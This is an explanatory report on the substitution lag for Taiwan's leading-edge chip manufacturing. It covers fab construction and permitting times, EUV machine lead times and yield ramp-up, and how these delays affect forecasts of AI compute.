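# How long it takes to replace Taiwan's leading-edge chip manufacturing, and what the delay does to forecasts of AI compute

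## What has to be replaced, and when the clock starts and stops

Most of the chips that train and run large AI models come from factories in Taiwan, and one company, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), owns nearly all of those factories. TSMC is a foundry, which means it manufactures chips that other firms, such as Nvidia and AMD, design. An earthquake, a blockade or a war could stop the Taiwanese factories. Governments and customers might also decide to get the chips elsewhere while the factories are still running. Either way, other factories would need years to take over. The substitution lag is the time from the loss of a source of chips, or from the decision to replace it, until equivalent output arrives from elsewhere.

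Forecasts of AI compute (the processing power available for AI) that allow for disruption in Taiwan need an estimate of how long it would take to replace its leading-edge chip manufacturing. Industry figures for a new chip factory range from about one year to about seven. Much of that spread arises because people start and stop the clock at different events and mean different things by "replace", rather than because they disagree about the engineering.

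### From a design to a data center

An AI accelerator, such as Nvidia's B200 or Google's TPU, is a processor built for the kind of arithmetic that neural networks do in large amounts. Engineers at the design company lay out its billions of transistors to fit the rules of one manufacturing process at one foundry, then send the finished layout to that foundry. The industry calls this handover tape-out.

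A foundry's factory is called a fab. Its raw material is the wafer, a thin disc of silicon that is 12 inches (300 millimeters) across in leading-edge fabs. McKinsey Global Institute describes a process of hundreds of steps, in which machines repeatedly print patterns on the wafer with light, deposit thin films, implant ions, etch material away and polish the surface flat. The usual measure of a fab's capacity is wafer starts per month, the number of wafers it begins to process.

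A finished wafer carries many copies of the same chip, called dies. Accelerator dies are large, so a wafer gives only dozens of usable ones, according to the *Methodology* for tracking AI chip components from Epoch AI, a research group that follows trends in computing. Some dies on every wafer fail, and the share that work is called the yield. Yield usually starts low on a new production line, so a fab can run all its machines and still ship few good chips.

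A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, such as TSMC's N5, N3 or N2. The numbers in these names are labels. The OECD notes in *The chip landscape* that below about 16 nanometers, progress from node to node has had more to do with new transistor structures and marketing than with shrinking. The leading edge means the newest nodes in volume production and those just behind them, which at TSMC in 2026 are N2, N3 and the N5 family. The main accelerators of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon use N3 or N5-family silicon. The N5 family includes the "4-nanometer" process used to make Nvidia's B200.

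After a wafer leaves the fab, its compute dies still need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips from other manufacturers, including SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States. TSMC joins the dies and memory stacks using CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), which places them side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* explains that conventional packaging cannot make the connections dense enough. Testing and cutting the wafer take one to four weeks, and packaging, final assembly and final tests take about eight more.

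Server makers then mount the accelerators on boards and in racks. AmCham Taiwan's *Taiwan Leans Into Artificial Intelligence Chips* quotes the chairman of Foxconn, the largest of these firms, as saying in April 2025 that Taiwanese companies had 90 percent of the AI server market. He was counting companies by nationality, and several of them assemble servers in North America. Finally, the data center operator has to find space, power and cooling for the racks before anyone can use them.

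### How much of this is in Taiwan

On December 4, 2026, Donald Trump said that TSMC makes nearly 100 percent of the world's chips. The fact check in News Made Clear's *TSMC makes nowhere near all the world’s chips* (2026) compared that claim with a market estimate that put TSMC's share of contract chipmaking revenue at 75 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Even that share is a poor guide to what the world would lose with Taiwan, because it measures revenue rather than output, includes old nodes and TSMC's plants abroad, and excludes chips that firms such as Intel make for themselves. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the market research firm IDC, uses a broader definition of the industry that includes such firms, and expects TSMC's share to be 44 percent in 2026.

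The figure cited most often in arguments about Taiwan is 92 percent, which was Taiwan's share of world capacity in 2019 for logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory) below 10 nanometers. A similar figure, "over 90 percent of the most advanced chips", is still in use, for example in DW's *Taiwan's AI surge fuels global power, amid growing risks* (2026). In April 2024 the US Department of Commerce used "more than 90 percent" for the most advanced logic chips, but as the share of one company, TSMC, rather than of Taiwan.

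Measuring capacity by location gives lower numbers, which depend heavily on the cut-off. The OECD put capacity for logic chips below 20 nanometers, as of September 2025, at 1.55 million wafers a month in Taiwan, 0.84 million in the United States and 0.39 million in China. These figures are in 8-inch equivalents. Leading-edge fabs use 12-inch wafers, which have 2.25 times the area, so Taiwan's capacity is about 690,000 of those a month. The OECD's cut-off also includes 14-nanometer lines, which can't make the chips Nvidia needs. Van Gerven's *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge* reports 2023 market data that put Taiwan at 68 percent of world capacity for 16/14 nanometers and better, and at 80 percent for processes that use extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the printing technique that nodes of 5 nanometers and below require.

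For those smallest nodes, Epoch AI assumes that TSMC had 85 to 95 percent of world capacity in 2024 and 2025, counting all its fabs worldwide. Nearly all of that capacity was in Taiwan, and the rest was at one fab in Arizona. Taiwan's share of the capacity that matters for AI was therefore probably between 80 and 90 percent in 2025. That share is falling. Intel and Samsung both brought 2-nanometer-class chips to market in the first quarter of 2026, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute expects the island to hold 61 percent of capacity from 2 to 6 nanometers in 2029, with the United States at 16 percent. Tung (2026), in *Taiwan at the Core*, reports this projection but cautions that it assumes that every announced construction schedule will be met, and that Intel and Samsung have already changed some of theirs.

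Finished accelerators depend on Taiwan more than their wafers do. All seven advanced packaging plants that Tung lists for TSMC were in Taiwan as of December 2025, and virtually every high-end accelerator uses TSMC's CoWoS packaging. So nearly every high-end accelerator made outside China's domestic supply chain in 2025 passed through Taiwan, even if its silicon came from Arizona.

Yet AI chips were a small part of what Taiwan's leading-edge fabs made. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity but only about 12 percent of the world's advanced logic output at 3 to 5 nanometers. Most of the rest went into phones, PCs and ordinary servers. Epoch puts the year's total supply at 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers, so 12 percent is roughly 32,000 to 35,000 wafers a month. That is about the capacity of the average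 advanced-logic fab in the OECD's data, which can process 72,000 eight-inch equivalents a month, or 32,000 twelve-inch wafers. The 2026 figure will be higher, because TSMC's revenue from high-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, grew 20 percent in the second quarter alone. Still, replacing the AI wafers would take far less capacity than replacing all of Taiwan's leading-edge output, provided that somebody can also package them.

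The output to be replaced is also growing. CoWoS capacity rose from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later, and Zeng gives TSMC's new goal as 125,000. TSMC has 13 more leading-edge and packaging fabs on the way in Taiwan. A country that matched Taiwan's 2025 output in 2030 would have replaced only a fraction of what Taiwan would have been making by then. Any definition of "equivalent output" therefore needs to specify whether it means output on the day of the loss or output as it would have been without the loss.

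### Where the clock starts and stops

The earliest of the three common starting points is the announcement, when the company may still lack permits, subsidies and a final design. Groundbreaking comes later, sometimes much later. By the spring of 2025, TSMC had announced the expansion that includes the fifth phase of its Arizona site. It broke ground on that phase on December 4, 2026, according to *President Trump speaks at TSMC groundbreaking ceremony in north Phoenix* (Corrado, Pardo and Spector, 2026).

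If the clock starts when Taiwan's supply is lost, the lag depends on how far along each replacement fab already is. Some fabs elsewhere would still be in design on that day, and others would be nearly ready. The building for TSMC's second Arizona fab was finished by April 2026, with volume production due in the second half of 2027. Measured from a loss in April 2026, its lag would have been between one and two years, if the engineers and equipment still arrived. Customers would not feel the loss immediately, because a wafer leaves the fab about ten weeks before the accelerator ships, and chips already past the Taiwanese stages would keep reaching them for a while.

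The possible end points spread over a longer stretch of time:

- First wafer: the line has processed a wafer from beginning to end. This shows that the equipment works and says little about yield.
- Risk production: the fab makes early chips for a customer before it has proved that the process is reliable, and the customer bears the risk.
- Declared volume production: the company announces regular output for sale. No rule fixes how much output that is.
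- Full capacity: the fab starts as many wafers a month as its owner planned.
- Matching the lost output: all the replacement fabs together deliver as many good chips as the missing source did.
- Chips running in data centers: packaging, server assembly and installation are complete.

For A14, the node after N2, TSMC plans risk production in 2027 and volume production in 2028, so the choice between those two events alone moves an estimate by about a year. Declared volume production is the item on the list that is easiest to misread. TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) dates high-volume manufacturing of N2 to the fourth quarter of 2025. Two quarters later, N2 brought in 3 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue, and in June 2026 TechInsights did not expect the first device with a TSMC 2-nanometer chip until the third quarter. This ramp took place in Taiwan,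 and TSMC reported good yield. A forecaster who takes "volume production" to mean large volumes will expect them several quarters too early.

In a hypothetical example, a company announces a fab in January 2030 and breaks ground in January 2031. Taiwan's output stops in January 2032, when the building is half built, and construction continues as planned.

| Event | Date | Years from announcement | Years from groundbreaking | Years from loss of supply |
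|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | January 2030 | 0 | – | – |
| Groundbreaking | January 2031 | 1 | 0 | – |
| Loss of supply | January 2032 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| First wafer | January 2033 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Risk production | July 2033 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Declared volume production | January 2034 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Full capacity | January 2036 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Full-capacity output running in data centers | July 2036 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |

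If the builder counts from groundbreaking to first wafer, the fab took two years. If an analyst counts from announcement to full capacity, the same fab took six. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only the totals will think the builder and the analyst disagree about how hard it is to build a fab.

The table has no row for matching the lost output because this fab may never do so. If it can start 30,000 wafers a month and the world has lost 120,000 a month, three more fabs of the same size are needed, and the lost output is matched only when the slowest of the four reaches full capacity.

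### Three questions that people confuse

C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said in April 2026 that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to ramp up, or three to five years in total, according to remarks reproduced by SemiWiki. McKinsey Global Institute gives 12 to 16 months in Taiwan and mainland China and about 24 months in the United States and Europe, but its figures cover only the time from the start of construction to initial production, exclude permits and design, and apply to a 28-nanometer fab, many generations behind the leading edge. In July, in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei spoke of "five to seven years". This figure is longer than his April one because it includes developing a new node, A14, before volume production. TSMC can make more N3 chips without that development work, but a rival without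 an equivalent process would have to develop one first.

A company copying its own process abroad is about the most favorable case for replacement, because the technology exists and its owner wants to transfer it. Even so, TSMC's N3 process went into volume production in Taiwan in late 2022 and should do so in Arizona in the second half of 2027, about five years later. That gap reflects TSMC's choices as well as technical difficulty. TSMC gives its newest node priority for land in Taiwan because it wants to ramp up production close to its research and development. It builds overseas when customers and governments make that worthwhile, and it would choose differently in an emergency.

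Nobody has ever replaced Taiwan's chipmaking capacity, so no past case shows how long it would take. Taiwan's capacity below 20 nanometers equals about 21 fabs of average size. The OECD counted another 0.62 million eight-inch wafer equivalents a month planned or under construction in the United States. If companies finished all of those fabs, total American capacity would reach 1.46 million, still less than Taiwan had running in September 2025, and most of it would already have customers. The replacement fabs would also be built at the same time, so their owners would compete for the same machines and experienced engineers. TSMC's overseas plants have so far been able to rely on its operations in Taiwan. The company does its main research and development there, and most of the Taiwanese chemical and materials suppliers now planning American plants are, according to Tung, moving only part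 of their operations.

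## Building the fab and installing its equipment

TSMC's C.C. Wei says a new fab takes three to five years. Building it takes two to three of those. In that time the company has to find a site, get permits, put up the building, fit out a cleanroom, connect power and water, and install and test about 2,000 machines, for which there is a waiting list. Contractors do much of this work in parallel, so the length of the project depends on which job finishes last.

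### From an empty site to a working line

A fab needs a large plot with reliable water and electricity. It also needs skilled workers, an international airport, and space for gas and chemical suppliers nearby. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey 2021), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, adds that the ground should be free of earthquakes and traffic vibration, although engineers can evidently work around earthquakes, which are common in Taiwan. While the company designs the plant, it applies for permits to build it and to release pollutants. Exyte, an engineering firm that designs and builds fabs, puts permits and design at 6 to 13 months in Taiwan and 14 to 20 in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*.

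Contractors then put up the building's shell. Will Hunt, then a research analyst at CSET, said in 2021 that this can take a year or more. The shell has to be stiff enough to limit vibration, which would stop the machines from printing accurately. Inside it, contractors build the cleanroom, where filters keep dust off the wafers. A large new fab has about 40,000 square meters of cleanroom. Other crews connect the electricity supply and build a plant that makes ultrapure water for rinsing wafers. VerWey cites estimates that a modern fab uses about five million gallons of water a day, and that a leading-edge one can use as much electricity in a year as 50,000 homes.

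Exyte gives a single construction time of 13 months in Taiwan and 24 in the United States and Europe. Neither Exyte nor Hunt gives separate times for the cleanroom, power and water. A single figure makes sense for planning, because crews work on these systems at the same time and the cleanroom can't be used until the power is on. Exyte reports that at one of its own projects, a plant for Siltronic that makes blank silicon wafers, the two main buildings were ready for equipment after 18 and 22 months.

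Installation starts at tool move-in, when the first machines enter the cleanroom. Each machine needs about 50 connections for utilities such as power, gases, water and exhaust, or roughly 100,000 for 2,000 machines, according to the trade magazine Semiconductor Digest. Technicians then calibrate each machine and run test wafers until it meets its specification. The fab's owner accepts machines one at a time as they pass, so acceptance can begin in a finished part of the cleanroom while builders are still working elsewhere. Hunt allowed up to a year to install and qualify the equipment, and another three months or more to reach volume production. TSMC's second Arizona fab is on a similar schedule, with machines going in during October 2026 and production due in the third quarter of 2027.

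### What Exyte's 19 and 38 months count

The best-known regional comparison is that a fab takes about 19 months to build in Taiwan and 38 in the United States. These figures come from a talk that Herbert Blaschitz, an Exyte executive, gave to chip industry leaders at a 2025 symposium. The talk's abstract, *Strategic Planning to Building Competitive Fabs*, doesn't include them, and published accounts of them differ.

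Semiconductor Digest reports that Blaschitz showed one very large fab in Taiwan, built in about 20 months for an American owner he declined to name. In its account, the 38-month American figure runs from permitting and design until the fab can start producing wafers. Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* instead gives the 19 months as an average for Taiwan, ending at "handover", when the builder passes the plant to its owner. If handover comes before the tools are installed, the two end points could be most of a year apart.

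VerWey's data suggest that Exyte's construction phases probably end at handover, and that the account in Semiconductor Digest probably has the end point wrong. VerWey took 635 fabs on new sites from World Fab Forecast, an industry database, and measured the time from the start of construction to the start of production, excluding permits and design. For fabs built between 2010 and 2020, the average was 642 days (about 21 months) in Taiwan and 918 days (about 30 months) in the United States. Exyte's construction phases are 8 months shorter than that in Taiwan and 6 months shorter in the United States, which is about the time a fast installation would need.

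The match is only rough, because VerWey's fabs are older and of every type. Construction time also depends on size. Four Taiwanese fabs in his data with capacity of at least 100,000 wafers a month averaged 731 days, or 24 months. The sources also conflict on Southeast Asia. It had the slowest construction of any region in VerWey's data for 1990 to 2020, at 781 days (about 26 months), yet Exyte ranks Singapore and Malaysia just behind Taiwan, at 23 months including permits. Some of the difference may be real improvement, and some may come from the choice of fabs.

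Exyte has a commercial interest in the comparison. It sells the remedy Blaschitz proposed for slow Western construction, a digital plant model called "virtual commissioning". He also advises chipmakers to build ahead of demand, which would bring firms like his more work. Exyte has helped build nearly 300 fabs and should know how long they take, but neither account names the fabs behind the averages. In VerWey's data, American construction also took longer than Taiwanese, but by 43 percent rather than the 85 percent in Exyte's.

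| Stage | Taiwan | United States | Can overlap with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site, permits and design | 6–13 months | 14–20 months | Tool orders; detailed design can run on into construction |
| Shell, cleanroom, power and water | 13 months | 24 months | One another, and the manufacture of the tools |
| Delivery of tools | 12 months or more from order | The same | Everything before installation |
| Installation and acceptance | 6–12 months | 6–12 months | The last of the cleanroom work |

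Exyte's totals assume construction begins at the low end of the permit range, in month 6 in Taiwan and month 14 in the United States. Adding installation after handover brings the time to first production to 25 to 31 months in Taiwan and 44 to 50 in the United States. An owner can shorten this by starting to move tools in early, while slow permits can add half a year. A forecaster who uses 38 months as the time to American wafers may well be leaving out equipment installation.

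### Why regions differ

Permitting explains less than half of Exyte's gap, though it gets most of the blame for slow American construction. Building in the United States takes 19 months longer than in Taiwan, with 8 of those months coming before construction starts and 11 during it. If American permits and design took only as long as Taiwan's, the total would fall from 38 months to 30. VerWey argues for permitting reform, but the nine-month difference in his data arises after construction begins, when a company already has most of the permits it needs to build.

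Working hours account for part of the rest. Tom's Hardware notes that Taiwanese contractors build around the clock, while American and European ones do not. Blaschitz estimates that a large fab takes 30 to 40 million hours of work. At 2,000 hours per worker per year, that is an average of roughly 9,000 workers over 24 months, or 16,000 over 13 months. Matching Taiwan's speed requires enough skilled workers, such as welders of high-purity gas pipes, to staff a second and third shift.

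Taiwanese crews also waste less time. Blaschitz said that their drawings leave out half of what a Western drawing contains, because the workers do the same job every day and don't need it. According to the consulting firm BCG, few people in the United States and parts of Europe have the skills because those places went years without a steady flow of new fabs. In VerWey's data, the number of new American fabs per decade fell from 55 in the 1990s to 22 in the 2010s, while construction time rose by 38 percent. Taiwan built 27 fabs in the 2010s, not many more than the United States, so the number of projects can't fully explain the difference in speed. But Taiwan's fabs are close together, and the same contractors and suppliers can move from one to the next.

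Governments in Asia also prepare sites in advance. Singapore offers chipmakers industrial estates that already have power and roads. Taiwan's science parks provide cheap land, water and electricity, and sometimes faster approvals. BCG estimates that expanding or refitting an existing plant takes one to two years less than building on an empty site, regardless of location.

In the United States, Clean Air Act permits have been the main obstacle. VerWey cites a 2017 White House report that put the process at 12 to 18 months for some large projects. The Environmental Protection Agency later set itself a goal of deciding within six months. The rules can also slow a fab already running, since new machines may change its emissions. A flexible permit for an Intel fab in Oregon let the company make 150 to 200 changes without a new review each time, which saved it hundreds of business days.

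Subsidies could have added a longer delay. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of projects they fund, and full studies filed between 2010 and 2018, for all kinds of projects, took 4.5 years on average. In 2022, *What Environmental Regulations Mean for Fab Construction*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warned that money from the CHIPS Act, which subsidizes American chip factories, could bring fabs under this requirement. An October 2024 law exempts certain fabs from it. The law didn't shorten the ordinary permitting process, because state and local governments issue most environmental permits, as CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction* explains.

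The exemption also doesn't stop local opposition. Tom's Hardware's *CHIPS Act beneficiaries mired in NIMBY fights and two-year permits* describes three subsidized projects where environmental reviews and protests had kept construction from starting: a Micron memory fab in New York, an SK hynix memory plant in Indiana and an Amkor packaging plant in Arizona. Residents near the Amkor site worried about the plant's water use. In an emergency, a government could waive permits and pay for night shifts, but it would have much more trouble producing thousands of experienced fab builders within a year.

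### The queue for machines

Equipment accounts for more than 80 percent of a fab's cost, and the hardest item to get is the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes it. One machine fills 40 freight containers, which travel on 20 trucks and three cargo planes.

ASML (2026) expects to ship around 65 standard EUV machines in 2026 and plans to ship 30 percent more, or about 85, in 2027. In July it was still studying another 30 percent increase for 2028, which would bring the number to about 110. Newer models also process more wafers, so the machines shipped in 2027 should add about 45 percent more wafer capacity than those shipped in 2026, according to Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). ASML can reach these shipment numbers in its existing cleanrooms. It also sells upgrades that let customers get more wafers from machines they already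 own, without waiting for new ones.

TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster* reports that an EUV machine arrives more than a year after it is ordered. Assembly and testing take less than half of that time, and ASML is cutting them from 22 weeks to 15 or 16, partly by doing fewer tests. This does little for a customer who has no place in the production schedule, and by July 2026 ASML had sold nearly all its EUV output for 2027 and a good part of 2028. A chipmaker that orders its first machine in December 2026 should therefore expect delivery in 2028 at the earliest, unless another customer gives up a place.

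In its results for the end of 2025, ASML said that it had "plenty of time" to prepare for 2027 demand, according to Futurum's *ASML Q4 FY 2025 Earnings*. Deliveries in 2026 depended partly on whether customers had their cleanrooms ready, so buildings were holding up machines. But in October 2026 ASML said that its planned supply would fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028, and some customers were asking about orders for 2029 and 2030, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). An analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, quoted in Lapedus's *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production* (2026), thinks that TSMC, the largest buyer, could get 38 of 88 machines in 2027 but would like about 45.

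Other tools are easier to get but still take months. TrendForce cites lead times of up to 12 months in 2026 for the machines that etch wafers and deposit thin films on them. Before the chip shortage of 2021 to 2023, most tools for 12-inch wafers took three to six months, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Demand, lead times soar for 300mm equipment*.

During that shortage, equipment lead times went from six months to more than 18 in less than a year, DIGITIMES reported in April 2022. Later forecasts for tools other than EUV reached 18 to 30 months. Evertiq named the older deep-ultraviolet lithography machines, which leading-edge fabs also need, as the scarcest. For EUV machines, an ASML executive gave a lead time of about two years in 2021, and TheElec's *Shortage of chip needed for equipment production exasperating situation, sources say* gave 18 months at another point in the shortage.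 Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said the company could meet at best 60 percent of demand for advanced lithography machines, TechSpot reported. In July 2022 Wei said that late tools would push some of TSMC's capital spending for that year into 2023, according to AnandTech's *TSMC and ASML* (2022).

Lead times of 24 to 30 months date from 2022, when toolmakers couldn't get enough parts, including the chips that control their machines. A forecaster shouldn't use those lead times in an estimate for 2026. Toolmakers are now building more than ever, but a new customer might still wait two years for an EUV machine because other customers have already bought the output. Losing Taiwan could bring the parts problem back, since toolmakers would be looking for chips in a much worse shortage than that of 2022.

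Whether the queue for machines delays a fab depends on where the fab is and when its owner orders. An American project that orders its machines on the day it applies for permits has about three years before the building is ready, so a two-year wait would not delay it. In Taiwan the building can be ready in 19 months, and the same wait would leave it empty for five months. An emergency program that built at Taiwanese speed in Texas or Bavaria would face the same problem.

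### How many EUV machines one fab needs

The number of machines depends on how many wafers the fab starts, how many times each wafer goes through an EUV machine, and how many wafers a machine handles in an hour:

machines = (wafers per month × EUV exposures per wafer) ÷ (wafers per hour × 730 hours per month)

The hourly rate must be an average over the whole month, including repairs and idle time, so it is well below a machine's top speed. The inputs below are illustrative assumptions for a fab that starts 30,000 wafers a month.

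| Case | EUV exposures per wafer | Average wafers per hour | Machines needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 15 | 130 | 5 |
| Middle | 20 | 100 | 9 |
| High | 25 | 80 | 13 |

In the middle case, the fab processes 30,000 wafers a month with 20 exposures each, or 600,000 exposures. One machine can do 73,000 a month, so the fab needs nine machines (8.2 rounded up). Doubling the fab's capacity roughly doubles the number of machines. A newer node usually needs more exposures, and therefore more machines.

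Nine machines are about seven weeks of ASML's output in 2026. They would be nearly enough to make all the AI wafers of 2025, which came to 32,000 to 35,000 a month based on Epoch AI's figures. The obstacle for a single fab of this size is therefore the owner's place in the queue, not ASML's total output. The 38 machines TSMC is expected to receive in 2027 would equip four such fabs, but TSMC already has plans for them. If Taiwan's fabs stopped, ASML could send the machines meant for them to other sites, but several companies would probably be bidding for them at once.

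### How fast TSMC builds at home

On October 15, 2026, TSMC announced a new 3-nanometer fab in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, with production due in the first half of 2028, 14 to 21 months after the announcement. Neither TSMC nor the city has disclosed the fab's capacity, according to Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026).

That is faster than the 25 to 31 months in the table above, probably because construction began before the announcement. At the average pace in VerWey's data, 21 months from the start of construction, a fab that opens in the first half of 2028 would have broken ground between April and September 2026, before the announcement. TSMC may also build faster than average. It has already completed 20 fabs and packaging and testing plants in Tainan, and another 3-nanometer fab there should start mass production in the first half of 2027. The machines for the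 new fab have to arrive during 2027, and by July ASML had almost nothing left to sell for that year. TSMC must be counting on orders it placed earlier, or on machines it can move from other lines.

The Tainan schedule is close to the shortest anyone could hope for, because TSMC is copying a process it already runs in the same city, with its own engineers and regular contractors, and has a better claim on ASML's output than any other chipmaker. An estimate that a new leading-edge fab outside Taiwan will go from announcement to production in less than 20 months assumes that its builders will match TSMC at home. The planned Tainan date is also only for the start of production.

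TSMC can increase 3-nanometer output faster by converting existing lines than by building new fabs, and it is converting some of its 5-nanometer capacity while the new fabs go up. Conversion avoids the wait for a building and many of the machines, but it reduces 5-nanometer output, which some AI accelerators still use. Outside Taiwan, only the very few companies that already own a fab with EUV machines could do the same.

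## Raising the yield

A new fab still can't make sellable chips when its last machine passes its acceptance test. Each machine works on its own, but a chip needs hundreds of steps in a row, and a small error in any of them can ruin it. Wei allows one to two years for raising the yield. *Semiconductor design and manufacturing* (Bauer, Burkacky and colleagues at McKinsey, 2020) gives 12 to 18 months from installed tools to full capacity. Where a fab falls in that range, or whether it takes longer, depends mostly on whether the process already works somewhere else.

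### From test wafers to volume production

Engineers start with short sequences of steps. They might build only the transistors, or only two layers of wiring, and check that the lines have the right width and the layers line up. Then they run wafers through the whole process to make a test chip, usually a large block of SRAM, the memory built into processors. SRAM repeats one small cell many millions of times, so a failed bit shows exactly where on the wafer something went wrong. An engineer can cut the wafer at that spot and examine it under an electron microscope.

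Some faults come from particles shed by worn machine parts, and cleaning and better maintenance get rid of most of these. Other faults are systematic, such as a machine etching slightly too deep near the wafer's edge or a pattern printing badly on every die. Engineers can remove these only by changing the recipe or the design rules, and a change that fixes one step can disrupt a later one.

The transistors also have to be fast enough, and efforts to improve speed and yield can interfere with each other. In early 2025 Intel was trying to improve both in 18A, its first 2-nanometer-class process. It later decided to settle performance first and then work on yield month by month, according to TrendForce's *Intel Says 18A May Reach Strong Margins by 2027* (2026).

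Before a foundry opens a process to regular orders, it has to show that the chips will last, a step called process qualification. Engineers run test structures and finished chips at higher temperatures and voltages than in normal use and look for known kinds of wear. Insulating layers can fail, transistors slow down with age, and current slowly pushes metal atoms along the wires until a wire breaks. A common test from JEDEC, the industry's standards body, runs 77 chips from each of three production batches for 1,000 hours at 125°C, and none may fail.

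Heat speeds up aging by a factor that engineers estimate with the Arrhenius equation:

acceleration = exp[(E ÷ k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

Here E is the activation energy of the failure, k is Boltzmann's constant and the temperatures are in kelvin. With a typical E of 0.7 electronvolts, 1,000 hours at 125°C correspond to about nine years at 55°C, but only about 13 months at 85°C. Busy AI accelerators run closer to 85°C, so engineers raise the voltage as well.

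A thousand-hour test takes six weeks, and extra staff can't shorten it. If a test fails, the engineers have to change the process, make new batches and start again, which adds about five to six months at the wafer processing times given below. After the process passes, each customer still has to approve its own chip on the new line.

Customers who can't wait buy wafers during risk production and accept that some may be worthless. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, and finance chief, David Zinsner, said in *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026) that Intel began risk production of 18A-P, a refined version of 18A, in the second quarter of 2026. Intel plans risk production of the next node, 14A, for the second half of 2027 and high-volume production for 2028. The first 14A chips will be Intel's own products, so Intel will bear the risk itself.

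In the last stage, the ramp, the fab starts more wafers each month while its engineers are still removing defects. Intel's output of 18A wafers grew by more than 50 percent between the first and second quarters of 2026.

### What defects do to a large die

Suppose that chip-killing defects land on a wafer at random, with an average of D per square centimeter. A die with area A then catches A × D of them on average, and the chance that it catches none is

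Y = exp(−A·D)

This is the Poisson yield formula. At D = 0.5, a 1 cm² phone processor has a yield of 61 percent. An 8 cm² AI die on the same wafer has four defects on average, and only 2 percent of such dies have none.

Real defects tend to cluster, and clustering helps large dies. Zinsner told analysts that some 18A wafers were "yielding a lot less and some are yielding a lot more", as Tom's Hardware reported. Imagine that half of a fab's wafers have 0.1 defects per cm² and the other half 0.9. The average is still 0.5, but the good wafers yield 45 percent on an 8 cm² die and the bad ones almost nothing, which gives 22 percent overall instead of 2. Engineers usually allow for this with the negative binomial formula:

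Y = (1 + A·D/α)^(−α)

The parameter α describes the clustering. A small value means heavy clustering, and as α grows the result approaches the Poisson yield. Values around 2 are common.

AI chip designers also plan for defects. Nvidia's H100, a die of about 8 cm², contains 144 identical processing units, and Nvidia sells its top version with 132 of them switched on. If testing finds a few defective units, Nvidia switches those off and sells the die at full price. It can sell dies with more defective units as a slower model. On-chip memory has spare rows for the same reason. A defect still ruins the die if it hits a circuit that has no duplicate.

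The formula should therefore include only the part of the die that can't tolerate a defect. Chip designers don't publish the size of that part. The last column of the table assumes that it is half the die, or 4 cm², and that defects land at random. At D = 0.5, the other 4 cm² has two defects on average, and almost never more than the 12 that the H100 can tolerate.

| Defects per cm² | 1 cm² die, Poisson | 1 cm² die, clustered (α = 2) | 8 cm² die, Poisson | 8 cm² die, clustered (α = 2) | 8 cm² die with spare circuits |
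|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 64% | 2% | 11% | 14% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 83% | 20% | 31% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 91% | 45% | 51% | 67% |

Cutting defects from 0.5 to 0.1 per cm² raises output of the phone chip by half and output of the AI die with spare circuits fivefold. A wafer has room for about 60 dies of 8 cm², so a fab would get roughly 8 sellable AI dies per wafer at the higher defect rate and 40 at the lower one. At 0.5 defects per cm², a fab that starts 30,000 wafers a month therefore makes about as many AI chips as a mature fab that starts 6,000. Forecasters who convert a new fab's wafer starts into accelerators without adjusting for yield can overstate its early output by several times.

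Poor yield wouldn't necessarily stop companies from using such a line after a loss of Taiwan. One high-end accelerator sells for more than foundries usually charge for a whole leading-edge wafer, so eight working chips per wafer would still be worth making. The shortage of chips would be a bigger problem than the lost profit.

### A few rounds of correction a year

Engineers learn whether a process change worked when the wafers made with it come out of the fab. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade group, said in 2021 that wafers spend about 12 weeks in the fab on average, and 14 to 20 weeks if the process is advanced. Electrical testing of the finished chips starts only after that.

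If testing, finding the cause and choosing a remedy take another four weeks, one full round of correction takes 18 to 24 weeks, which allows two or three rounds a year.

Fabs can avoid part of the wait. They inspect wafers between steps, run short sequences of steps that take days or weeks, process urgent batches first at each machine, and test many changes in parallel. These methods catch a particle or a misaligned layer early, but a fault that appears only when the finished circuit runs at full speed can't be found until the wafer has gone through every step.

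Long processing times also make it expensive to increase production too soon. By the time final testing reveals a fault, every wafer further back in the line may already have it. With a 17-week process, about 20,000 wafers are in the line at any time at 5,000 wafer starts a month, and nearly 120,000 at 30,000 starts a month. A fab owner who fills a new line before the yield is acceptable risks losing all of those wafers to an undiscovered fault.

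If each round removes 40 percent of the remaining defects, three rounds lower the density from 0.5 per cm² to 0.30, then 0.18, then 0.11. The three rounds take 54 to 72 weeks, or about 12 to 17 months. At that rate, defects halve roughly every six to seven months.

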